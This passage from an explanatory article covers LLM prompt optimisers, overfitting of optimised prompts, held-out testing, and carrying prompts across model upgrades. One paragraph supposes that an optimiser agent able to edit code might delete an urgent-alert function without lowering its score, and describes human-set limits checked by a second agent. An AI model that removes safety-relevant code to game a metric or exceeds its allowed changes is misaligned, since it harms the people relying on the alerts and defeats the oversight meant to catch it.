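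The exact tie is a coincidence that depends on the choice of rollout budget. The plain method first scored 45.7 on HoVer with 620 rollouts. Chen then gave it about as many rollouts as GEPA and reported the better result. With the first score, its average would have been 59.6, a point and a half behind GEPA. Each figure also comes from a single run, and other experiments with these benchmarks show that such figures can easily vary by several points.

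GEPA's lead on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math fits the idea that a diagnosis helps most when a failure could have come from any of several steps, though LiveBench-Math uses only one model call. With GPT-4.1 mini, more search narrowed the gap on HotpotQA, where the plain method reached 63.7 with 6,120 rollouts. The extra rollouts didn't help when the model was Qwen3 8B.

On PUPA, the plain method produced a short prompt with one general rule about removing private details. GEPA's prompt was about four times as long and included many special cases from the training examples, which did not help on the new requests.

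Chen ran a similar test on StablePrompt, an optimiser that uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Without that training, StablePrompt classified text just as well, at about a third of the cost. The untrained version scored about two points lower on tasks that required free-form answers and on a broad test of knowledge.

Dumitrescu and colleagues at the software company UiPath built ReAPO, an optimiser that also reads failures but drops the pool and uses a single agent. In each round the agent runs the program on all the training examples, examines up to 15 of the worst results, works out which module was responsible and edits that module's prompt. If the score falls, it normally goes back to the earlier version. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, ReAPO averaged 68.5 on HotpotQA and 54.3 on HoVer, the best scores in their comparison. It needed two to seven times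 fewer rollouts than GEPA across the six tasks.

Chang and Chen also revised one prompt repeatedly, and matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts. Their method's advantage grew with a stronger optimiser model. The optimiser's strength may therefore explain why greedy search did badly in GEPA's own test, where a small model diagnosed the failures. A pool of varied candidates protects a search from bad edits, which a stronger model makes less often.

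A further test of ReAPO is the most relevant for a team with its own rules and procedures. Dumitrescu and colleagues removed the tools for inspecting failures and used GPT-5 as the optimiser model. Scores on public benchmarks held up, but scores on specialised business tasks fell well behind. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 already knew what the public benchmarks required, whereas it could not have known how a particular insurer handles claims. The furniture shop's refund rule is also private, so reading failures should help the shop more than it helps on the public benchmarks.

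### Playbooks and changes to the program itself

ACE, from October 2025, builds up a playbook of advice instead of writing one finished prompt. Dumitrescu and colleagues describe it as dividing the work among three language-model roles: a generator that attempts the task, a reflector that studies the result, and a curator that updates the playbook. ACE goes through the training examples several times and refines its advice one example at a time, which takes far more model calls than most optimisers need. The generator needs the playbook when the system is in use, so a team has to adopt part of ACE along with the text it produces.

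Other optimisers change the software around the model. FAPO, from a team at Cisco, uses the coding agent Claude Code to run the program, work out which step caused each failure and propose a change. It changes prompts first. If that stops helping and the failures point to a fault in the program's design, it may change settings or add steps.

People write a document that states what FAPO may change. A second agent checks each proposal against those limits, and looks for leaked data or anything incompatible with the scoring. These limits are important once an optimiser can edit code. For example, the shop's program has ordinary code that texts the duty manager about urgent complaints, and an agent that could edit that code might delete it without lowering the program's score.

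FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons, covering six tasks and three models, by 14.1 points on average. Most of that lead came from changes to the program's structure. Where FAPO changed only prompts, its average lead was about 4 points. In the six comparisons where it also changed the structure, the average was 33.8. On HoVer, FAPO added more searches for evidence, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 84.4, compared with 59.7 under GEPA. The results varied widely between runs because FAPO found a useful structural change in only some of them.

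On IFBench, FAPO added code that corrects an answer when it breaks a constraint, and GPT-4.1 mini's score rose to 93.7. In a product, checking a word limit in code is better than asking a model to count. The benchmark score needs more scrutiny, especially of how the code came to handle the test constraints, because they are of kinds that don't appear in the training examples.

AutoSaddler, from Park and colleagues, can change the harness of an agent that carries out long tasks, meaning its prompts, its tools and the code that controls when it acts or stops. One AutoSaddler agent reads the source code and the traces from a small batch of tasks, looks for the cause of a failure and writes a patch. AutoSaddler tests the patch on the same batch and, if the score rises, on a separate development set. A second agent compares the runs before and after the patch, and records what the patch fixed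 and broke. A third uses these records to combine useful changes from earlier versions.

Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout and tested on types of task or software projects that the optimiser hadn't seen:

| Benchmark | Original agent | GEPA | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 (a simulated smartphone assistant) | 53.0 | 54.6 | 62.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 37.3 | 42.5 | 46.9 |
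| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work on a command line) | 40.0 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

These figures come from one optimisation run per benchmark, and the Terminal-Bench test has only 40 tasks. A second run on GAIA2 scored 58.6, still four points above GEPA.

When Park and colleagues removed the rules that steer the agent towards different kinds of patch, 91.5% of its patches changed only wording, such as prompts, tool descriptions and reminders, and the GAIA2 score fell to 56.9. Wording and code changes fixed failures about equally often (58% and 55%), but wording changes broke 17% of the cases that had worked before, compared with 8% for code changes. An instruction in a system prompt can affect everything an agent does, while a repair to one tool affects only the tasks that use it.

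Changes to code can also do wide damage. In one experiment, Park and colleagues removed the development set and the comparison of runs before and after each patch. The agent then added a tool for sending progress messages and redirected the ordinary message tool to it. On the development tasks, which the researchers still tracked, the share of previously solved tasks that now failed rose from 8% to 22%. The finished agent scored 50.6 on the test, lower than the agent the optimiser started with.

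## Checking that the gain holds on new inputs

An optimiser reports the winning prompt's score on the same examples it used to pick the winner. That score is usually higher than the prompt would get on new inputs, because the prompt may have won partly by luck.

### How luck picks a winner

Suppose the furniture shop tries 100 prompts, and every one of them rates urgency correctly 70% of the time. The shop scores each prompt on 20 complaints. The chance that a particular prompt gets 18 or more right is

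$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{20-k}=0.02785+0.00684+0.00080\approx 3.55\%.$$

The chance that none of the 100 prompts scores at least 90% is $0.9645^{100}$, or about 3%, so the shop has about a 97% chance of finding one that does. The top prompt will score 93% on average, but it will average 70% on new complaints.

A larger set of examples reduces the problem. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is about 10 points with 20 examples and 2 with 500. With 500 complaints, the best of the 100 prompts would typically score about 75%.

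This calculation assumes that the prompts succeed and fail independently. In practice the shop would score them all on the same complaints, and a complaint that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the others. If all 100 prompts produced identical ratings, the chance of seeing a score of 18 or more would be 3.55%, the same as for a single prompt. Real prompts fall somewhere in between. Suppose they all get the same seven complaints right and the same three wrong, and vary independently on the other ten. No prompt can then score above 17, but the chance that at least one reaches 17 is 94%, and its score of 85% is still 15 points above its true accuracy.

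Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out how much of a winner's lead is real. Let $s$ be the spread (standard deviation) of the real differences between $K$ candidates, and $e$ the spread that luck adds. On fresh examples, the best-scoring candidate leads the average candidate by

$$\text{measured lead}=\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2},\qquad \text{real lead}=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times\text{measured lead}.$$

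The factor $\kappa_K$ grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for four to 1.77 for sixteen. If the real differences between candidates have a spread of 3 points and luck adds noise with a spread of 6, the top scorer of sixteen will look 12 points better than average but really be 2.4 points better.

### How large the error is in practice

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The program kept a rewrite whenever it scored higher on a fixed selection set, and the researchers tested the resulting prompts on 600 other examples. The final scores on the selection set were 13 to 20 points higher than on the other examples when the set had 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. In the Banking77 runs with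 16 examples, scores rose by an average of 12.5 points on the selection set but fell by 0.6 points on the other examples.

They also ran GEPA with 16 validation examples, using Qwen3.5-4B as the executor and the larger Qwen3.8-27B to write the prompts:

| Task | Starting prompt | Gain on validation examples | Gain on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | One sentence | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | One sentence | 18.8 | 1.2 |
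| GSM8K | One sentence | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC | GEPA's own earlier best | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77 | GEPA's own earlier best | 25.0 | 4.1 |

When the optimisers started from the one-sentence prompts with the same budget and 256 validation examples, the gain on those examples and the real gain differed by at most 3 points. The larger set didn't increase GEPA's real gains, because scoring each prompt on fewer examples had let it try many more prompts within the budget. A small validation set can therefore lead to a good prompt but give a useless estimate of how good it is. On TREC, however, the larger set raised MIPROv2's real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

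None of this undermines the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, since they measured those on separate test questions.

Hu and Tang tried statistical tests and other stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but none reliably beat keeping whichever prompt scored higher. One possible reason is that a prompt that scores well by luck is already hard for the next candidate to beat. The strictest rules also rejected many real improvements.

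*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* describes a way to judge a validation gain before running a test. The researchers took the score difference between the old and new prompts on each example, subtracted the average gain, and flipped the signs at random. They simulated as many candidates this way as the optimiser had tried, and kept the best one. They repeated this 20,000 times to estimate the gain to expect from luck alone. The table shows four runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash. SkillOpt is an optimiser that edits a document of advice for the model. The rows use different scores, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

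| Run | Validation gain | Typical gain from luck | Gain on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Wikipedia questions | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, Wikipedia questions | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, mathematics | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

The two mathematics runs had the same validation gain, but SkillOpt had made 20 attempts on 50 examples, while GEPA had fully scored only three candidates on 100. Judging an optimiser's result therefore requires knowing how many prompts it tried and on how many examples. Even a large validation gain can mislead. With Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised its selection score on the Wikipedia questions by almost 16 points, but the score on new questions fell by 3.

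Sometimes the validation result holds up. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a program refined three prompts for extracting facts from hospital discharge summaries, using 150 notes. The results were similar on 150 unused notes and on samples of 1,000 and 5,000. However, these results show only how well different prompts agreed with each other, and prompts can agree on a wrong answer.

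### What theory can guarantee

The earlier example used a fixed list of 100 prompts. An optimiser writes new prompts after seeing the examples, so it is in effect choosing from every prompt it might have written. Learning theory deals with this by giving every possible prompt a weight before anyone looks at the data. These weights, together called a prior, add up to at most 1.

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, took the weights from a language model. A prompt's weight $P$ is the probability that the model would write exactly that text. In its simplest form, the resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every prompt satisfies

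$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The reasoning is that the guarantee may fail with a total probability of $\delta$, and each prompt gets a share of that allowance in proportion to its weight. An improbable prompt gets a tiny share, so it needs a wide margin.

Take 1,000 examples, 95% confidence and a cost of 3 nats per token, which means that the language model gave each token a probability of about 5%. For a prompt of 20 tokens, $\ln(1/P)$ is 60 and the margin is about 0.18. For 200 tokens it is 600, and the margin is about 0.55. If the longer prompt made errors on 10% of the training examples, the guarantee is only that it will make errors on no more than 65% of new ones. (The more general formula that Akinwande and colleagues use gives 0.19 and 0.55.)

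The guarantee is much more informative with short prompts and plenty of data. Akinwande and colleagues applied it to prompts for classifying photographs. For the large ImageNet dataset, it put an upper limit of 32% on the error, within 6 points of the actual test error. This helps explain why people can try many short prompts on a big dataset without much overfitting.

Few teams have that much data. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, improved the guarantee for small datasets by choosing better weights. Their task was to decide whether online comments were hate speech, using 150 to 300 examples. Before using the language model to calculate a prompt's probability, they told it that the prompt would be about classifying hate speech. This made sensible prompts more probable. For "Does this input contain hate speech?", $\ln(1/P)$ fell from 39.6 to 26.9.

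They then had an optimiser minimise the guaranteed error instead of the training error. The best guarantee was an error of at most 88% with the uninformed weights and at most 47% with the informed ones. The 47% guarantee was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", whose actual test error was 11%. Optimising for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt with the lowest training error, 8.7%, but a test error of 14.1%. The differences in test error are within the margins of uncertainty, and Madras and colleagues accept that the 47% guarantee is too loose to be useful by itself.

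They also tried learning the weights from prompts that had worked in an earlier run. In their theory, examples used to shape the weights can't also count towards the guarantee. The learned weights gave a limit of 70% and a test error of 10.4%.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. The number of examples must grow in proportion to the length of the prompt for performance on them to carry over to new ones in general, which they summarise as needing more examples than tokens. Long optimised prompts often break that rule. In Chen's experiments, GEPA's prompts for the Wikipedia questions had over four times as many tokens as there were examples, yet the score on new questions still rose sharply. A gain can hold even with too few examples to guarantee it, particularly when most of the gain comes from a simple rule such as answering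 briefly.

Gao and colleagues optimised a system prompt on just two AIME problems, chosen from 30 because success rates on them varied widely between prompts. With this prompt, a small Qwen model's accuracy on the next year's competition rose from 47.0% to 54.0%, and it also improved on three other sets of competition problems. The prompt contained general advice about thinking aloud and trying alternatives. Training on only one problem gave flat or worse results on new problems. The two-problem method helped a smaller model less, with a best gain of 1.4 points on the next year's AIME.

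On IFBench, using fewer examples caused overfitting. Training on one example raised the training score by 38 points but the test score by only 0.3, while training on all 64 raised them by 15 and 4.4 points.

A fresh test set is much more useful than these formulas to anyone releasing a prompt. If the prompt is final before anyone looks at the test examples, there is only one prompt, so $P$ is 1. With 1,000 test examples, the margin is then about 0.04, however long the prompt is.

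### Why optimised prompts fill up with narrow rules

A prompt can also overfit through its content. An optimiser that learns from failures processes only a few at a time, and the easiest correction is often a rule about those cases. The next batch leads to another rule, and little in the process leads the optimiser to remove the old one.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, illustrate the difference with a counting task. "List each item in the input one by one before producing the final count" helps with almost any input. A rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps only when there are tomatoes. They describe a prompt's inefficiency as

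$$\text{length in tokens}\times(1-\text{average scope of its rules}),$$

where a rule's scope is the share of inputs to which it is relevant. In principle, an optimiser should minimise the error plus a penalty proportional to this quantity. Nobody can easily measure scope, so their optimiser, TextReg, approximates the penalty with language-model judgements:

1. A model sorts each proposed correction into a general rule, a patch for one case or a change of style, and drops the patches and style changes. It also consults a record of earlier corrections, because a rule that keeps coming up is more likely to be general.
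2. After each rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower.
3. If either has happened, the optimiser model gets advice to shorten or generalise the prompt in the next rewrite. It must still make any correction that the task needs.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then tested them on puzzles with five and seven. The model has to either work out the order of the objects from clues or track them as people swap them. During optimisation, GPT-4o wrote the prompts and Qwen2.5-7B ran them. The scores below are averages over four other small models. The fixed prompt asks only for step-by-step reasoning.

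| Puzzle | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, as many calls as TextReg | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

TextReg did best on all four, but part of its lead over ordinary TextGrad came from making twice as many calls to GPT-4o. When both made the same number of calls, TextReg led by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

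The change of model also explains some of the lead. On tracking seven objects, TextReg beat TextGrad by 10.3 points when Llama 3 8B ran prompts developed with Qwen, but by 3.2 points when Llama also ran the prompts during optimisation. So the main results reflect two changes at once, harder puzzles and a different model.

In a separate measurement on the seven-object puzzles, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens while accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens and scored 47.0%. Shortness alone didn't account for TextReg's higher score, because a third optimiser, REVOLVE, produced even shorter prompts, at 131 tokens, that scored 43.9%.

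On new three-object puzzles, however, TextGrad beat TextReg by about two points. A team that tested only on examples like its training data would have picked TextGrad without knowing that its prompts would do worse on larger puzzles.

### Which edits go with gains

If some kinds of edit usually failed, a reviewer could look for them in a revised prompt. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) searched for such patterns in about 20,000 prompt revisions from DSPy, TextGrad and GEPA across eleven benchmarks. Their main analysis used only the 2,095 DSPy revisions. They used the other 17,708 for a rougher check of whether the effects were in the same direction.

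GPT-4o rated the prompts on qualities such as clarity and irrelevant material. Gong and Wen then compared revisions that increased a quality with revisions that didn't, giving more weight to some revisions so that the two groups had similar starting prompts. They did this for twelve qualities and five types of task, which made 60 comparisons. Eleven looked significant at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three. Only two survived a correction for the number of tests:

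- Revisions that added prompts for the model to monitor its own reasoning went with a gain of 6.2 points on sequential tasks.
- Revisions that added irrelevant or redundant material went with a loss of 6.0 points on the same tasks.

Both results come from one benchmark, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. The second result is also shaky. Gong and Wen use word count as a rough stand-in for irrelevant material, but longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points on this benchmark.

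Two more associations survived in a separate set of 15 comparisons of the inserted wording itself. Phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" went with a loss of 10.3 points in mathematics, mostly on one of the two benchmarks. Requests to be brief or simple went with a loss of 8.3 points on logic tasks, perhaps because they discouraged reasoning.

The study is observational, so it can't show that these edits caused the changes. An optimiser may add "make sure to" when a prompt is already doing badly, and it often changes several things at once. In the revisions Gong and Wen studied, for example, adding step-by-step language went with slightly lower mathematics scores, though the difference wasn't significant. But when they tested a structured request for step-by-step reasoning on 25 mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 28% to 60%. Their findings suggest what to test, but they aren't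 a reason to reject a prompt because it contains "make sure to".

### A checking procedure

The furniture shop could check an optimised prompt like this:

1. **Set aside the held-out complaints before starting.** Neither the optimiser nor anyone writing feedback for it should see them. Remove duplicates, and keep all messages from the same customer in the same set.
2. **Run the optimiser several times with different random seeds.** Use validation scores to choose one prompt, and record how much the runs differed.
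3. **Score the seed prompt and the chosen prompt on the same held-out complaints, once.** Compare them complaint by complaint.
4. **Repeat the comparison on complaints from a different source**, such as a later month or another sales channel.

Leaks in the first step can greatly inflate the measured accuracy. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), an optimiser that received the test examples as feedback reached 95.3% accuracy on them, compared with 73.4% when it didn't. Exact copies are easy to miss. Hu and Tang split their examples by identification number and later found 12 questions whose text appeared on both sides of the split, though removing them didn't change the conclusions.

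Running the optimiser with several random seeds shows whether it reliably produces good prompts or whether one good result was luck. If the shop wants to know how well the method works, it should test the prompt from every run and report the average. If it only wants to know whether one prompt is good enough to release, it can test just that prompt.

The comparison in the third step is more sensitive when it uses the same complaints for both prompts. Suppose the seed prompt gets 210 of 300 right and the new one gets 228, a gain of 6 points. If these scores came from two unrelated samples, equally good prompts would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time. But suppose the shop finds that the new prompt corrected 36 ratings and spoiled 18, while the other 246 stayed right or wrong as before. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to help as to harm, and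 a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 11 points.

The shop should also read the 18 spoiled cases. If they include the one about the lamp that smells of burning, the better average may not justify using the new prompt.

A few dozen held-out examples can reveal a badly inflated score but are too few to measure a small gain. Hu and Tang rescored the first and last prompts of each run on 64 unused examples. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. They estimate that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred examples.

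*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) is a good model for the fourth step. The optimiser chose a prompt for a research assistant using 24 validation tasks, and the researchers then tested it on 500 tasks covering 254 topics, none of which had come up during optimisation. The score on these tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than in validation but clearly more than chance would explain.

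Once the shop has seen the held-out results, it can't use the same complaints to choose a different prompt and then report that prompt's score as a fair test. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined what happens across 12 optimisation runs when researchers pick the rejected prompt that scored best on the test data. On average, that prompt scored 0.021 higher than the one the optimiser had returned, but the difference was −0.001 after correcting for having picked the highest of several noisy scores. If the first prompt fails, the shop needs new complaints to test another.

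## Moving an optimised prompt to another model

These checks test a prompt with only one executor model. The furniture shop will eventually change models, either because a newer one is better or cheaper or because the provider withdraws the old one. The prompt may not suit the replacement.

Some of the text in an optimised prompt describes the task, such as the rule that only the accounts team can approve refunds, and any competent model can use it. Other lines correct errors specific to the model the prompt was optimised for. Suppose the shop's model rates polite complaints too low, and the optimiser adds "If the customer sounds relaxed, consider a higher rating." A model that doesn't make this error may still follow the line and rate minor complaints, such as a squeaky drawer, "high".

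Anthropic changed a rule in the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for newer models, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) by Thariq Shihipar, who works on the tool. The prompt used to tell the model to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted a rule that was wrong for some users and for very complex code. Newer models have better judgement about comments, and the instruction is now "Write code that reads like the surrounding code".

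### How much of the gain carries over

Agrawal and colleagues ran the most encouraging test. They optimised prompts with Qwen3 8B in both roles, then used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini:

| Task | Seed prompts | Prompts from Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
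| AIME | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

The borrowed prompts kept about three quarters of the gain, and on average they beat the prompts that MIPROv2 and TextGrad had optimised for GPT-4.1 mini directly. But half of the nine-point gain came from HotpotQA, where the advice to answer briefly helps any model. Most of the gain disappeared on the two mathematics tasks, though these are single runs and the AIME scores were already unreliable.

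Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found no average benefit from moving optimised prompts between models. They ran GEPA separately for eleven models on a task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, then tried each model's prompt on every other model. Accuracy was on average 1.4 points lower than with the receiving model's original prompt. They concluded that a prompt fitted to one model's failures doesn't generally fix another's.

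In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested the best prompts from seven models on other models, using 559 chess puzzles. Of 49 combinations, 31 did better than the receiving model's original prompt, 16 did worse and two matched it.

The prompt that most improved its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse. The only prompt that helped all seven others came from Jev 1.13, a much weaker player. With that prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles, compared with 14.5% originally and 16.3% with the best method that optimised for DeepSeek itself.

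The contents of the prompts may explain this. Flash Lite's best prompts consisted mostly of worked examples, which don't suit every model. An optimiser that adds only examples raised Flash Lite's score by six points but lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, from 31.7% to 23.2%. Jev picks its answer from a list of legal moves, so it can't lose points for bad formatting. A prompt can therefore help it only by improving its choice of move.

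On average, a model does better with a prompt made for it. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) turned four models' reasoning into written advice and found that a model's own advice added 3.5 points on average, while another model's added 1.3. The gap varied by task. When models predicted which error a program would raise, their own advice added 6.0 points and another model's added 4.4. When they worked out a program's input from its output, their own advice added 3.5 points and another model's lowered the score by 0.7.

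Very small models may be unable to use a prompt written for a large one. In *PMPO* (2025), a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 77% on a navigation task with its own optimised prompt but 58% with the prompt from a Qwen model about twenty times its size. The researchers say that prompts consistently work best on the model they came from, but in their own results Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% with its own prompt and 86% with the large Qwen model's.

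Moving a prompt to a stronger model usually works better. Gao and colleagues' prompt for a small Qwen model also helped a larger one from the same family. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompt tuned for a Flash model raised the stronger Pro model's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%, though Flash itself scored 91% with the same prompt.

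A prompt optimised for one capable model may not help another. According to *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually also helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, though by less, and a few did worse than the original prompt. Some of the prompts Fu and colleagues tested on other models scored below a plain request for step-by-step reasoning, but the puzzles had also become harder. The optimisation method may not work with another model either. On HelpSteer2, most of the methods that worked with Claude Haiku 4.5 failed with Nova Lite.

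### Keeping the prompt when the model changes

Many teams replace the model's name in their software and leave the prompt alone. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured what this does when models judge whether documents are relevant to a search. After an upgrade from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0, the new model got wrong 22.6% of the judgements that the old one had got right. That figure leaves out the old mistakes that the new model corrected, so overall accuracy may still have risen. The loss also depended on the prompt. The upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 lost 4.8% of the correct judgements with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

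*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares reusing a prompt with adapting it, using 128,000 labelled examples at Amazon. The task was to extract facts such as colour or screen size from product listings. The system keeps the task description word for word and searches for a better output format and layout for the new model. It rejects any prompt whose output other software can't read, and goes back to the last good prompt if the new one scores clearly worse.

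They warn that model upgrades frequently break prompts, but in their results unchanged prompts did nearly as well as adapted ones. With text input, adaptation added between 0.5 and 1.5 points to scores of 75 to 78. For the two Claude models it added about half a point and raised the cost of each request from 5 cents to 16. They also conclude that task descriptions carry over reliably, but the system never tried rewriting them, so the experiment can't show whether different descriptions would have done better.

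The saving in labour was much larger. Experts needed about 60 working days to adapt a prompt to one model by hand. The automated system needed two days of supervision, and the scores were about the same.

### Shorter prompts for newer models

If newer models have fewer bad habits, they should need fewer corrections. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". It published no scores, and coding tests may not detect changes in, for example, how well the comments suit the user. Anthropic also moved some of the text elsewhere, putting instructions on reviewing code into files that the model opens when it needs them and advice on using tools into the tools' descriptions.

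Shihipar also found contradictions in the old setup. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the user's files and the request came from different people. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but doing so took effort.

His article led the cloud company Upsun to try the same with an agent that reviews code. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* reports that the company cut about 80% of the agent's prompt and removed all four of its sub-agents without reducing quality. Reviews cost less than half as much and finished about 25% sooner. The main tests used Claude Opus 5 both before and after the changes, so they show that the old prompt was too long for that model, but not that older models needed the extra text. Much of the saving probably came from removing the sub-agents, which had each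 been reading the same files.

The quality claim depends on 25 handwritten test cases. A prompt that spoiled one review in ten would still pass all 25 about 7% of the time. Upsun also dropped five cases that the short prompt had failed, after finding that the failures were false alarms and that the old prompt had passed only because it contained a matching phrase. That is a good reason to drop them, but a team that looks for faults only in the cases its new prompt fails will tend to favour the new prompt.

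Long prompts can also do harm. Another Upsun agent repeatedly found a performance problem but didn't report it, because someone had added a narrow rule for an unrelated case.

A controlled comparison by Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, supports the same conclusion. Khan wrote a strict prompt for school mathematics problems that told the model to use only the numbers given and no outside common sense. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. With a plain request to think step by step, GPT-4o deducted the missing guests twice, and the strict prompt prevented this. Overall, GPT-4o got 97 of 100 problems right with the strict prompt and 93 with the plain one. GPT-5 did worse with the strict prompt, getting 94.0% of 1,317 problems right, compared with 96.4% with the plain one. Khan attributes this to the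 newer model following the rules too literally.

The loss on GPT-5 is too large to be chance. The gain on GPT-4o is less certain, because it comes from four problems, and chance alone would produce a difference that lopsided about one time in eight.

The pattern doesn't hold for every family of models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested five techniques, such as adding worked examples or asking for reasoning, on an older and a newer model from each of three families. The techniques helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes hurt its performance. Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from worked examples, and the results for Mistral were mixed. All six models are now old, so the shop would have to test its own prompt on its new model.

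### What to do when the model changes

The first step is to run both the seed prompt and the optimised prompt on the new model, with the same held-out complaints. Suppose the shop gets these scores, which are invented:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 70 | 84 |
| Optimised prompt | 78 | 81 |

The optimised prompt added eight points on the old model but lowers the score by three on the new one. The shop would have missed this if it had tested only the optimised prompt, because that prompt's score rose from 78 to 81. The shop should go back to the seed prompt and add only the rules it needs regardless of their effect on the score, such as the one about refunds.

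If the optimised prompt still scores higher, the shop can prune it by deleting one section at a time. If the score doesn't drop, the section stays out, and the next deletion is tested on the shorter prompt. Testing every deletion against the full prompt could lead the shop to remove two sections that contain the same rule, because deleting either one alone would look harmless.

Small losses can add up too. Ten deletions that each lower the score by half a point will look harmless on a small test, but together they lower it by five points. The shop should therefore compare the finished prompt with the unpruned one on a larger test set. It should also keep any rule that its examples don't test.

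The shop should also save the unpruned version for the next time it changes models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in prompts to the minimum that one model needed, then tested the shortened prompts on five others. Most still worked, but one made for Qwen2.5 32B failed on all five.

Re-optimising makes sense only if the new model still makes mistakes that better wording could fix, which the shop can check by trying a few handwritten prompts. Tursio, a software company, limits the work further by running its tests on the new model and changing only the prompts that fail. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tursio's first change of model took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. A company with hundreds of prompts might prefer *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which optimises prompts for both models on a few tasks and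 learns from these pairs how to convert the rest.

The costs of pruning and re-optimising depend on the price of a run. Upsun's 25 test cases cost about $20 before the changes, or 80 cents each. Suppose a similar agent has ten prompt sections and a larger set of 200 test cases, and that a GEPA run uses between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, as in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments:

| Step | Runs | Pruning | Re-optimising |
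|---|---|---|---|
| Score the seed and optimised prompts on 200 cases | 400 | $320 | $320 |
| Try ten deletions on 25 cases each | 250 | $200 | – |
| Run GEPA | 1,839 to 7,051 | – | $1,471 to $5,641 |
| Score the new prompt on the 200 cases | 200 | $160 | $160 |
| Total | | $680 | $1,951 to $6,121 |

Pruning is cheaper here mainly because it tests each deletion on only 25 cases. Testing the ten deletions on all 200 would cost $1,600, more than the smallest GEPA run. Pruning also makes later requests cheaper by shortening the prompt, whereas re-optimising often lengthens it.

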